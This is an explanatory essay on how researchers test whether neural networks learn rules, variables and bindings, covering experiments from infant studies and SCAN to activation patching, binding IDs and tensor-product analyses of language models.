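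Researchers who build explanations from latents often keep the error as an extra part of the network, which makes the rebuilt model give exactly the original output for the prompt they are studying. Because including the error guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the latents explain the output. In one large study from Anthropic, 39 per cent of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed through the error terms. In another study, the researchers judged that their diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

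Researchers who explain a behaviour in terms of latents can claim that certain directions are active on certain inputs and, after an intervention, that changing them by a given amount has a given effect. To claim that the latents account for the behaviour, they have to remove the reconstruction error and show that the behaviour is still there. When Marks and others removed the residual-stream errors from one such explanation, its performance collapsed. Even an explanation that passes this test describes one workable way of dividing up the activity, since a dictionary of another size would divide it differently.

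### Training a model with simpler units

Researchers can avoid the reconstruction by training a model whose own units are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many units.

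They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it while every other part was held at its average activity. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets found in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the selected parts badly damaged performance on the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

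In one task, the model used 12 parts and nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One MLP unit is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. Even in this circuit, single and double marks share a unit, and the rest of the network can distinguish them by its sign.

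An explanation in terms of learned features can predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list of lists needs two closing brackets, one model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from units to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

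A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve both simplicity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best models. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

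They have also tried using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. They took an ordinary model that was already trained and, without changing it, trained a sparse model to match its computations, along with translations between the two models' activities at every layer. They then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used an ordinary model with only four layers.

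## Behavioural tests of whether networks follow rules

Researchers can also test for rules without examining a network's units. They train the network on some combinations of items, test it on others, and infer that it has learned a rule if it also performs well on the new combinations. For example, a network trained on "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase foxes" could be tested on "foxes chase cats".

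How much such a test shows depends on how new the test items are. Bowers objects that modellers mostly test networks inside their "training space", where every feature of a test item has occurred in the same position during training. One well-known memory model recalled six-letter lists, more than 99.9 per cent of which were new, but its training had included every letter in every position. When other researchers kept certain letters out of certain positions during training, the model did poorly on lists that had those letters there. People can generalise much further. Someone who has learned to answer "one" to the spoken word "one", and "two" to "two", can also answer "duck" to a picture of a duck, which has no features in common with either word. Bowers agrees with the psychologist Gary Marcus that this requires a variable, as in the rule f(x) = x.

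### Infants and made-up syllables

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants could learn a rule of this kind. For about two minutes, each infant heard three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The researchers then played sentences made only of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long the infant looked towards the sound. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, and the average was 9 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the familiar pattern.

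The infants might instead have learned a sequence of speech sounds, such as voiced, unvoiced, voiced. A second experiment ruled this out by using syllables that such a sequence could not help tell apart, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. The infants might also have noticed only that ABB contains a doubled syllable. In a third experiment, both patterns, AAB and ABB, contained a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants told them apart.

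A simple recurrent network, which predicts the next syllable from the current one and its own earlier activity, failed the same test. It failed because training changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that the connection comes from. If "wo" has its own input unit and never occurs in training, that unit's activity stays at 0, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values and nothing the network has learned about "ga" applies to "wo".

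Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) reports that Marcus's group attributed the network's failure to an inherent limitation of every network that lacks symbolic operations. The group allowed that a network with explicit variables might succeed.

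Connectionists disputed this almost at once, including in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, a comment on the experiment. Some replied that the failure depended on how the modeller had encoded the syllables. Another group matched the infants' behaviour with networks that represented syllables by graded values instead of one unit each, so new syllables could resemble old ones. Others argued that infants might have mechanisms that help statistical learning to generalise, and that they could have learned them in their first seven months.

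The argument then turned to what to call a network that succeeds. Seidenberg and Elman thought that what matters is how the network behaves and which principles govern it, "not Marcus' attempt to label it". They are right that the label adds nothing to a prediction about syllables, but a network that can only detect whether two syllables match differs from one that stores the first syllable in a form any other rule could use. Both would pass the infant test, but only the second has a variable in the full sense.

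### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a larger test called SCAN for the recurrent networks that were then standard in machine translation. The network has to turn a command into a sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Thirteen words and a small grammar give 20,910 commands. They tried 180 versions of their networks on each of several splits of the commands into training and test sets.

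| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% |

In the first result, one network reached about 93 per cent after training on only 4 per cent of the commands. This is impressive, but the network only had to join familiar pieces. Even when the training set was half that size, every test command without "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average.

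The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the training data. The action LTURN occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network learned how to use it in combinations. JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump", so the network had no basis for treating jumping as the same sort of thing as running. The network's activity for "run" was close to its activity for "look" (a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction), but the nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

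Lake and Baroni then added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 per cent with eight examples, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. A program with the rule "x twice means x x" would have needed none of these examples, while a network that could only memorise whole commands would not have improved with any number of them. These networks were in between, which a total score near zero or near 100 would not have shown.

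The errors are more informative than the scores. One network that did well with "turn left" made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would almost certainly understand the second. So a score of 90 per cent here did not mean that the network had a rule and applied it with occasional slips.

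Later work changed some of the numbers but not this pattern. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that simpler, well-tuned models with attention generalise to some extent, including to a new action. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study in which convolutional networks, the kind often used for images, did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were again unsystematic. Recurrent networks also failed a test that required them to combine "around" and "right", which had not occurred together in training. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes their generalisation as "fuzzy, similarity-based".

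In the length test, networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions had to produce sequences of 24 to 48. When Lake and Baroni prevented the best network from stopping too early, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent. Stopping too early therefore accounted for much of its failure, although its accuracy still fell as the sequences grew longer.

### Training a network to be systematic

In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many learning problems governed by similar rules. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a standard network with no symbolic component. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality.

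In ordinary training on SCAN, "jump" always means the same thing, so the network can lower its error by memorising what each word does in each context. Under the new method, the network trained on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words changed from task to task. Each task included a few worked examples, which the network had to use to interpret new combinations. If "dax" means JUMP in one task and WALK in the next, remembering the earlier meaning doesn't help. The network can lower its error across tasks only by getting better at inferring a word's meaning from the examples and combining it with others.

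The researchers compared seven models with people on made-up instructions. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to reproduce human answers, which include characteristic mistakes. Ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic, and only the meta-trained network was both flexible and systematic. Devitt reports in a New York University news release that it matched and sometimes outperformed the human participants, and that it also beat GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models.

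Lake and Baroni say that this meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It does refute the claim that a standard network can't behave systematically, at least for tasks of this size. But the same design is unsystematic after ordinary training, so it isn't the mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. The systematicity came from the training tasks that Lake and Baroni chose. Children also get a great deal of practice with new words, so this dependence on training is not obviously a difference from people. The network still failed completely on SCAN's length test, which its training tasks had not prepared it for. The result also doesn't show whether the network succeeded by learning latent symbols or in some other way.

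### Arithmetic problems and puzzles

The same argument resumed over large language models, whose training data are so vast that it is hard to know what is new to them. In 2024 researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test into templates, so that they could vary the names and numbers. Someone who knows how to solve a problem should solve it equally well with different numbers, but most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions.

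Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a clause that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning.

The main rebuttal, from Desi Ivanova and colleagues, was statistical. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, a score will vary by about 3 percentage points from one set of questions to the next by chance, which could explain many of the differences between versions. The templates could also produce bigger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder. These points answer the first result well. They don't explain the kiwi result, although a model may make that mistake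 because it has learned that the numbers in school problems usually matter.

Apple's second study, in June 2025, used puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew, even when the instructions included the rule.

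The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that applies the rule correctly on 99.9 per cent of moves would solve seven disks without a mistake in 88 per cent of attempts, ten disks in 36 per cent, and fifteen practically never. We would therefore expect accuracy to collapse suddenly as disks are added, even if the system follows the right rule and only occasionally makes a mistake.

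Alex Lawsen made a different objection in a reply the same month. Writing out every move for the largest puzzles would exceed the limit on how much text the models could produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the models got no credit for them. The models could write a short program that would print the moves when Lawsen asked for that instead.

That last result shows that a model, like most people, can state a rule without being able to carry it out for thousands of steps. But length can't explain all of the study's results, because one model solved a Tower of Hanoi that needed 31 moves and failed a river crossing that needed only 11. The Apple team suspected that the Tower of Hanoi is much more common in training data. If so, the difference between the two puzzles has the same cause as the difference between "turn left" and "jump".

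### Games with unknown rules

The models in both Apple studies are now old. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of much the same ability. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what each control does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. Earlier in 2026, two leading models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

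ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two scores for one newer model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it can still read from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long.

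| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and the network's weights are the same in both columns. The effort setting makes a large difference on the Standard harness but little difference on the other one.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to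 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that identical conditions for every company keep the comparison fair.

Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing networks. But a low score on it can't show that a network is unable to work out a game's rules, since the network may have worked them out and then lost the result. In that case the format of the test caused the failure, just as the number of moves can cause failure in the Tower of Hanoi and the choice of training examples caused it for "jump". A researcher has to rule out all of these causes before attributing a failure to missing structure in the network.

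It is just as hard to tell what produced a high score. The press widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement, so the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved in OpenAI's experiment and scored far below 99.9 per cent, though on a different set of games.

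Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, all in November 2026. But success on one test of rules doesn't guarantee success on another. In ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

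Astra's notes give some idea of how it plays. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for mechanisms of particular colours. These are clearly symbols, and they are written in the order of the actions. In another setup, Astra had access to a computer and wrote programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where patrols would move. An ordinary symbolic program does part of the reasoning in that setup, so the score reflects the network and the program together.

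But the written symbols in the notes don't show that the network's activity contains anything similar. The network has to treat "8" as the same mechanism every time and connect it to the right object on the screen. It might do this with something like a variable, or with a large number of special cases that happen to cover these games, and the score would be the same.

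## Experiments that look for variables and binding inside networks

Researchers test whether a network uses variables or many special cases by changing its activity and checking whether its answer changes as it would if the network used variables. If a network stores which animal is the subject separately from what it knows about cats, researchers should be able to move "cats" from subject to object without changing anything else, as a programmer can with CHASE(cats, dogs).

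### Activation patching

The main method is activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. A researcher runs the network on "cats chase dogs" and on "foxes chase dogs" and records the activity. The researcher then runs the first sentence again, but replaces the activity at one place, such as the residual stream at "cats" after layer 10, with what the second sentence produced there, and lets the later layers continue from it. If the model's answer to who is chasing the dogs changes from "cats" to "foxes", the copied activity contains information that determines the answer. If the answer is still "cats", that information is somewhere else, or had already reached other tokens before layer 10.

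Patching copies activity from a real sentence, so it avoids the unnatural values that zeroing a unit can produce. It can also replace a token's whole list of numbers at once, so the researcher doesn't need to know which units matter. But this example wouldn't show how the network codes the sentence, because the answer would change to "foxes" whether the copied activity stood for foxes in general or for foxes as the subject. Experiments on variables therefore need pairs of inputs for which different codes would produce different answers.

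### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts which say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model has to name Bob's city. Its weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the researchers made up the pairing of Bob with Thailand for that prompt, so the pairing must be somewhere in the network's activity.

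They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, or "binding ID", that doesn't depend on the name or the country. The activity at "Alice" and at "France" would include the first tag, and the activity at "Bob" and at "Thailand" the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country with Bob's tag.

If so, patching should be able to change a country without changing who is paired with it. In LLaMA-30b, a language model with about 30 billion weights, the researchers replaced the activity at the first country with activity from the first country of another prompt. They kept the activity at all later words of the context fixed, so the change could not spread through them. If the new country was Italy, the model paired Alice with Italy and still paired Bob with Thailand.

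The model might instead have matched names to countries by their positions in the text. To test this, the researchers gradually altered the position information of the two names until the names had in effect changed places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries made the later country slightly more likely for both people, so this effect was a general bias unrelated to the pairing.

The simplest way to attach a tag is to add it. If a is the country and k is the number of the pair, the activity would be

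activity = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) is the vector for the country and b(k) is the vector for the tag. Feng and Steinhardt took many prompts and averaged the difference between the activity at the second country and at the first. Everything specific to particular countries should cancel out, leaving b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the tags, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand. The same method works for the names. The table gives the share of answers that still fitted the original pairing.

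| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the second swap cancels the first. If swapping tags merely disrupted the model, swapping twice as many would disrupt it more.

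Addition is enough here because a transformer has a separate stream for each token, so each sum contains only one word and one tag. If the model added both countries and both tags into a single list, swapping the tags would leave the total unchanged. A network that summarises a whole sentence in one list needs a stronger form of binding, such as the tensor product.

A symbol must also work in more than one setting. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from prompts with three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent), and then added tags measured on the same task or on others. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent with tags from the same task, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47 per cent with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried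 from two families, and swapping tags worked better in larger models. On one question-answering task, however, they found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

The tags are also unlike addresses in a computer's memory, which the computer can tell apart even when they differ by a single bit. A mixture of two tags usually worked as a tag as well, but when two tags in the same prompt were too similar, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between the two people.

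### Binding errors in images

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, often do badly when a picture contains many objects. Tags that can blur into each other may explain some of their mistakes. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one. The model had to describe the remaining shape.

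At the end of the caption, activity in the middle layers depended mainly on where the missing object was. A few layers later, it depended mainly on the object's colour and shape. The model therefore seems to tag an object by its place in the picture. Patching individual attention heads supported this. One group of heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, determined which place the model would describe. Another group, mostly in layers 21 to 27, retrieved the colour from that place.

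The researchers swapped the tags of two objects using the same kind of averaging as Feng and Steinhardt. They applied it to the keys, the signals that attention heads compare to decide where to copy from. When they made the swap in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the colour of the other 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the two positions. The swap was much less effective in the earlier layers.

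The model has more trouble keeping objects apart when they share colours and shapes. In a grid of nine, it described the missing object correctly 99 per cent of the time when all the objects were distinct, and 89 per cent when many of them shared features. The place information was also weaker when features were shared. Assouel and colleagues replaced the activity at the end of the caption with an average from the easier pictures in which the missing object was at the same place.

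| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Weak place information is therefore one cause of the errors. Without the patch, the model has to work out which place the caption has left out. The patch supplies this information, but half of the gap remains. Some errors probably arise when the model retrieves the features, although an averaged patch may also be a poor substitute for the activity that a particular picture needs. The study covers only one model, and nobody has explained why shared features weaken the place information.

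### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Binding a name to a country is simpler than what a computer program does with a variable, because a program can also set one variable to the value of another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs of this kind. Given the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, for example, the network has to follow three steps to find that z is 8. The programs used in the experiment had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractors. After training on 450,000 programs, the network was right on over 99.9 per cent of new ones.

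Its accuracy did not rise smoothly.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answered with a digit, almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Often gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99% and above | Followed the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked as often as it did because the researchers' method of generating programs tended to put the values of long chains on early lines.

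To trace how the final network finds an answer, they ran each program a second time with a different number at the start of the chain, such as b = 3. They then patched activity from this run into the original one, one token and layer at a time. Wherever this changed the answer from 8 to 3, the activity contained the value of z. In layer 6 the value was still at the "8". Over the next layers it moved to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and then to the question at the end. One attention head in layer 8 took part in the second and third steps. This suggests that the network doesn't use a separate mechanism for each step, as it would if it had learned a set of special cases.

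The network still used its shortcut, though. When the answer was on the first line, it usually sent the number straight to the end of the program after the first layer, without passing it along the chain. The general mechanism overrode this only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. The network therefore scored 99.9 per cent by combining a rule with a shortcut, although the score alone would suggest a single rule.

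Wu and colleagues also separated the variable's value from its name. In the 512-dimensional residual stream, they found 10 directions that tracked the value and 26 that tracked the name. Patching only the value directions had the predicted effect in 92 per cent of cases, and patching only the name directions did so in 87 per cent. They describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, in which a name is used to look up a value, as in a computer.

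The comparison with a computer has limits. The programs used only 26 letters and ten digits, all of which appeared many times in the network's training, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could use a new variable. For chains of four steps, the researchers could not trace the signal past the second step, although the network still answered correctly. The value may have been stored in several places at once, so changing it in one place might not change the answer.

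### From tokens to variables and back

These experiments used small networks or simple pairings. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, using the ABA and ABB patterns from the experiment with infants. The model received two complete examples made of random tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a third, and had to supply the last one. It was right 95 per cent of the time.

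They proposed that it does this in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads in the early layers turn tokens into variables. In "ga ti ga", a head at the last token finds the earlier token that matches it. It then copies that token's position in the example and leaves out its identity. The result is the same for "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo".
2. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they copy the variable that came last in the earlier examples.
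3. Retrieval heads in the later layers turn the predicted variable back into a token. If the variable is A, they copy the first token of the incomplete example.

The last stage resembles what programmers call dereferencing, which means using an address to fetch whatever is stored there.

The patching test for variables uses a carefully chosen pair of prompts. Shortened to one example each, they look like this:

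| Run | Example | Incomplete item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ga ti ga | wo fe | wo |
| Other run | ti ga ga | fe wo | wo |
| Original, with activity at the last "ga" from the other run | ga ti ga | wo fe | fe, if the activity codes the variable |

The last token of the example is "ga" in both runs, but it repeats the first token in one and the second token in the other. If the activity at that token encodes only the token itself, patching changes nothing. If it encodes the variable, the model should complete "wo fe" with "fe". Neither run has "fe" as its correct answer, so patching can't produce it by copying an answer from one run to the other.

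Yang and colleagues measured the effect with the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

s = (new answer − old answer after patching) − (new answer − old answer before patching)

If patching raised the logit of "fe" from 2 to 8 and lowered that of "wo" from 9 to 5, then s = (8 − 5) − (2 − 9) = 10. Scores were high for early-layer heads at the last token of each example, and for middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt. A second pair of prompts, with the same rule but different tokens to complete, produced high scores for later-layer heads. Consistent with the three stages, the heads also copied from the expected places, and the early heads' outputs were similar whenever the variable was the same, even if the tokens differed.

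The heads in the first two stages might represent which rule applies rather than variables. With only two rules, the last item of an example is an A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a head that indicated only the rule would pass the same patching test. Distinguishing these possibilities would require rules in which the same variable appears in different patterns. The last stage is better evidence for variables in the full sense, because the retrieval heads can fetch whatever token is in the right place.

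### How the training data matter

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked when such mechanisms develop. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task, with one example per prompt. They averaged each network's activity at the last token of the example over many ABA prompts, and again over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity and added the ABB average. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts for which this changes the answer to the one the opposite rule would give. A high rate means the network represents the difference between A and B in the same way for all tokens and uses it to answer.

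| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is less informative than the second, because networks trained on few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they had no rule for the intervention to flip. The networks in the second row all did well on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. When half of the tied tokens only ever served as A and the other half only as B, a network could succeed by learning each token's role, and apparently it did so.

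Li and Webb then reversed the roles at test time, so tokens that had always been A became B. This is close to the test Bowers asked for, which puts familiar items in positions they never occupied in training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed when all their tokens had been tied to a role, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed however many tokens had been tied. With thousands of tokens, learning the role of each one may have been harder than learning the rule.

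The changing word meanings probably made Lake and Baroni's network systematic for the same reason, which is that a network learns a general rule when the data make the alternatives slow or useless. Networks trained on 50 or 100 tokens eventually developed a high flip rate, but long after their accuracy had stopped improving. With 50 tokens, a network with about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it could do the task, while one with 86 million weights had a rate of zero at that point. The smaller network took longer to learn the task, perhaps because it had too few weights for the statistical solution.

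The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help with symbols, such as the separate matrices that control where a head copies from and what it copies, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention. With a large vocabulary it reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Its flip rate fell in the same way when they tied tokens to roles. How it represents the variables is still unknown. On a second task, which required the networks to bind entities to attributes, the flip rate fell from 100 to 44 per cent as more tokens were tied to one role.

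Unlike Llama3-70B, the small transformers had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They kept the two tokens to be completed in separate subspaces, one for A and one for B. Suppose the final layer reads out whichever token is in a certain subspace. The network follows one rule by leaving the two tokens where they are, and the other by gradually rotating the activity over several layers until the tokens have swapped places. Li and Webb suspect that a network needs more varied rules before it develops the large model's mechanism, but they have not tested this.

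### Fitting a symbolic structure to a network

Patching is best at testing one binding at a time. McCoy and colleagues instead tried to write down a formula for a network's entire representation of its input. Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether tensor products can take the place of the activity that a network has learned to produce. Their simplest case is a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector E, and the other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from E. The method then has four steps:

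1. The researchers choose the fillers and the roles. The fillers here are the letters. The roles might be positions counted from the left, from the right or from both ends.
2. They set up a formula in which each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r: E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.
3. They adjust f, r, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the real E over many lists.
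4. They discard the encoder, give the formula's output to the original decoder, and count how often it still produces the whole list correctly.

The last step makes this a test of how the network uses its activity. A formula could match most of the numbers in E and still miss the ones the decoder depends on, as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can.

For ten networks trained to reverse lists, counting from both ends was at least 99.98 per cent accurate in every case. Counting from the right did nearly as well, but counting from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role, which records the letters but not their order, also failed. McCoy and colleagues found that this last scheme did work for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Having more numbers to adjust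 isn't enough to make a scheme succeed. One that described each letter by its two neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than counting from both ends, which had 21.

Language models aren't designed to compress a sentence into one vector, but McCoy and colleagues guessed that the activity at a full stop might summarise the sentence before it. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27b, by training an extra network to reconstruct the sentence from that activity. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the extra network was always right, even when the activity was replaced with the output of a formula that combines each word with its role. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the activity at the full stop seems to record mainly the order of the words.

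This doesn't show that the language models use the structure, since the extra network did the reading. In a more demanding test, McCoy and colleagues replaced the activity of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the formula's output in every layer, at every input word that varied. The model then did arithmetic, logic puzzles, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical exercise, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The formula needed roles specific to each task, such as "adjective of the object", and for each word it had to include the earlier words as well.

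### Moving one word

If the formula is right, a researcher can edit one part of a sentence. In "The spy helped the clever poet", the formula includes "clever" bound to the role of object adjective. The edit subtracts that product and adds "clever" bound to the role of subject adjective:

new activity = old activity − (clever as object adjective) + (clever as subject adjective)

GPT-OSS then responds as if the sentence had been "The clever spy helped the poet". In one of the grammatical exercises, moving an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time. Edits can also change a filler. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

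The edits also show that GPT-OSS keeps the identity of a word fairly local but spreads its role in the sentence over several tokens. To replace one word with another, it was usually enough to change the activity at that word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less often unless the researchers also changed the activity at later words. Someone who looked for "clever as object adjective" at the word "clever" would therefore find only part of it.

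These results would be less impressive if the network had a separate vector for every combination, like the John-subject units that Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed, because a formula with enough freedom could learn each vector individually. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while fitting the formula, for example by leaving out every list with C in third position. If the network stored C-in-third-place as a separate item, the formula could not predict its vector. For a list with three withheld combinations, matching the three letters to the three empty places would be guesswork, with a one in six chance of being right. The formula did far better than that for almost all of the networks. One exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

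This is the best evidence so far that trained networks combine roles and fillers systematically. But the researchers withheld the combinations only from the formula, and the networks had trained on them. Other studies have found that a network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever the subject often makes mistakes when the word is the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in their training data. If so, a network can have the structure of a symbol system and still fail the tests of new combinations described in the last section.

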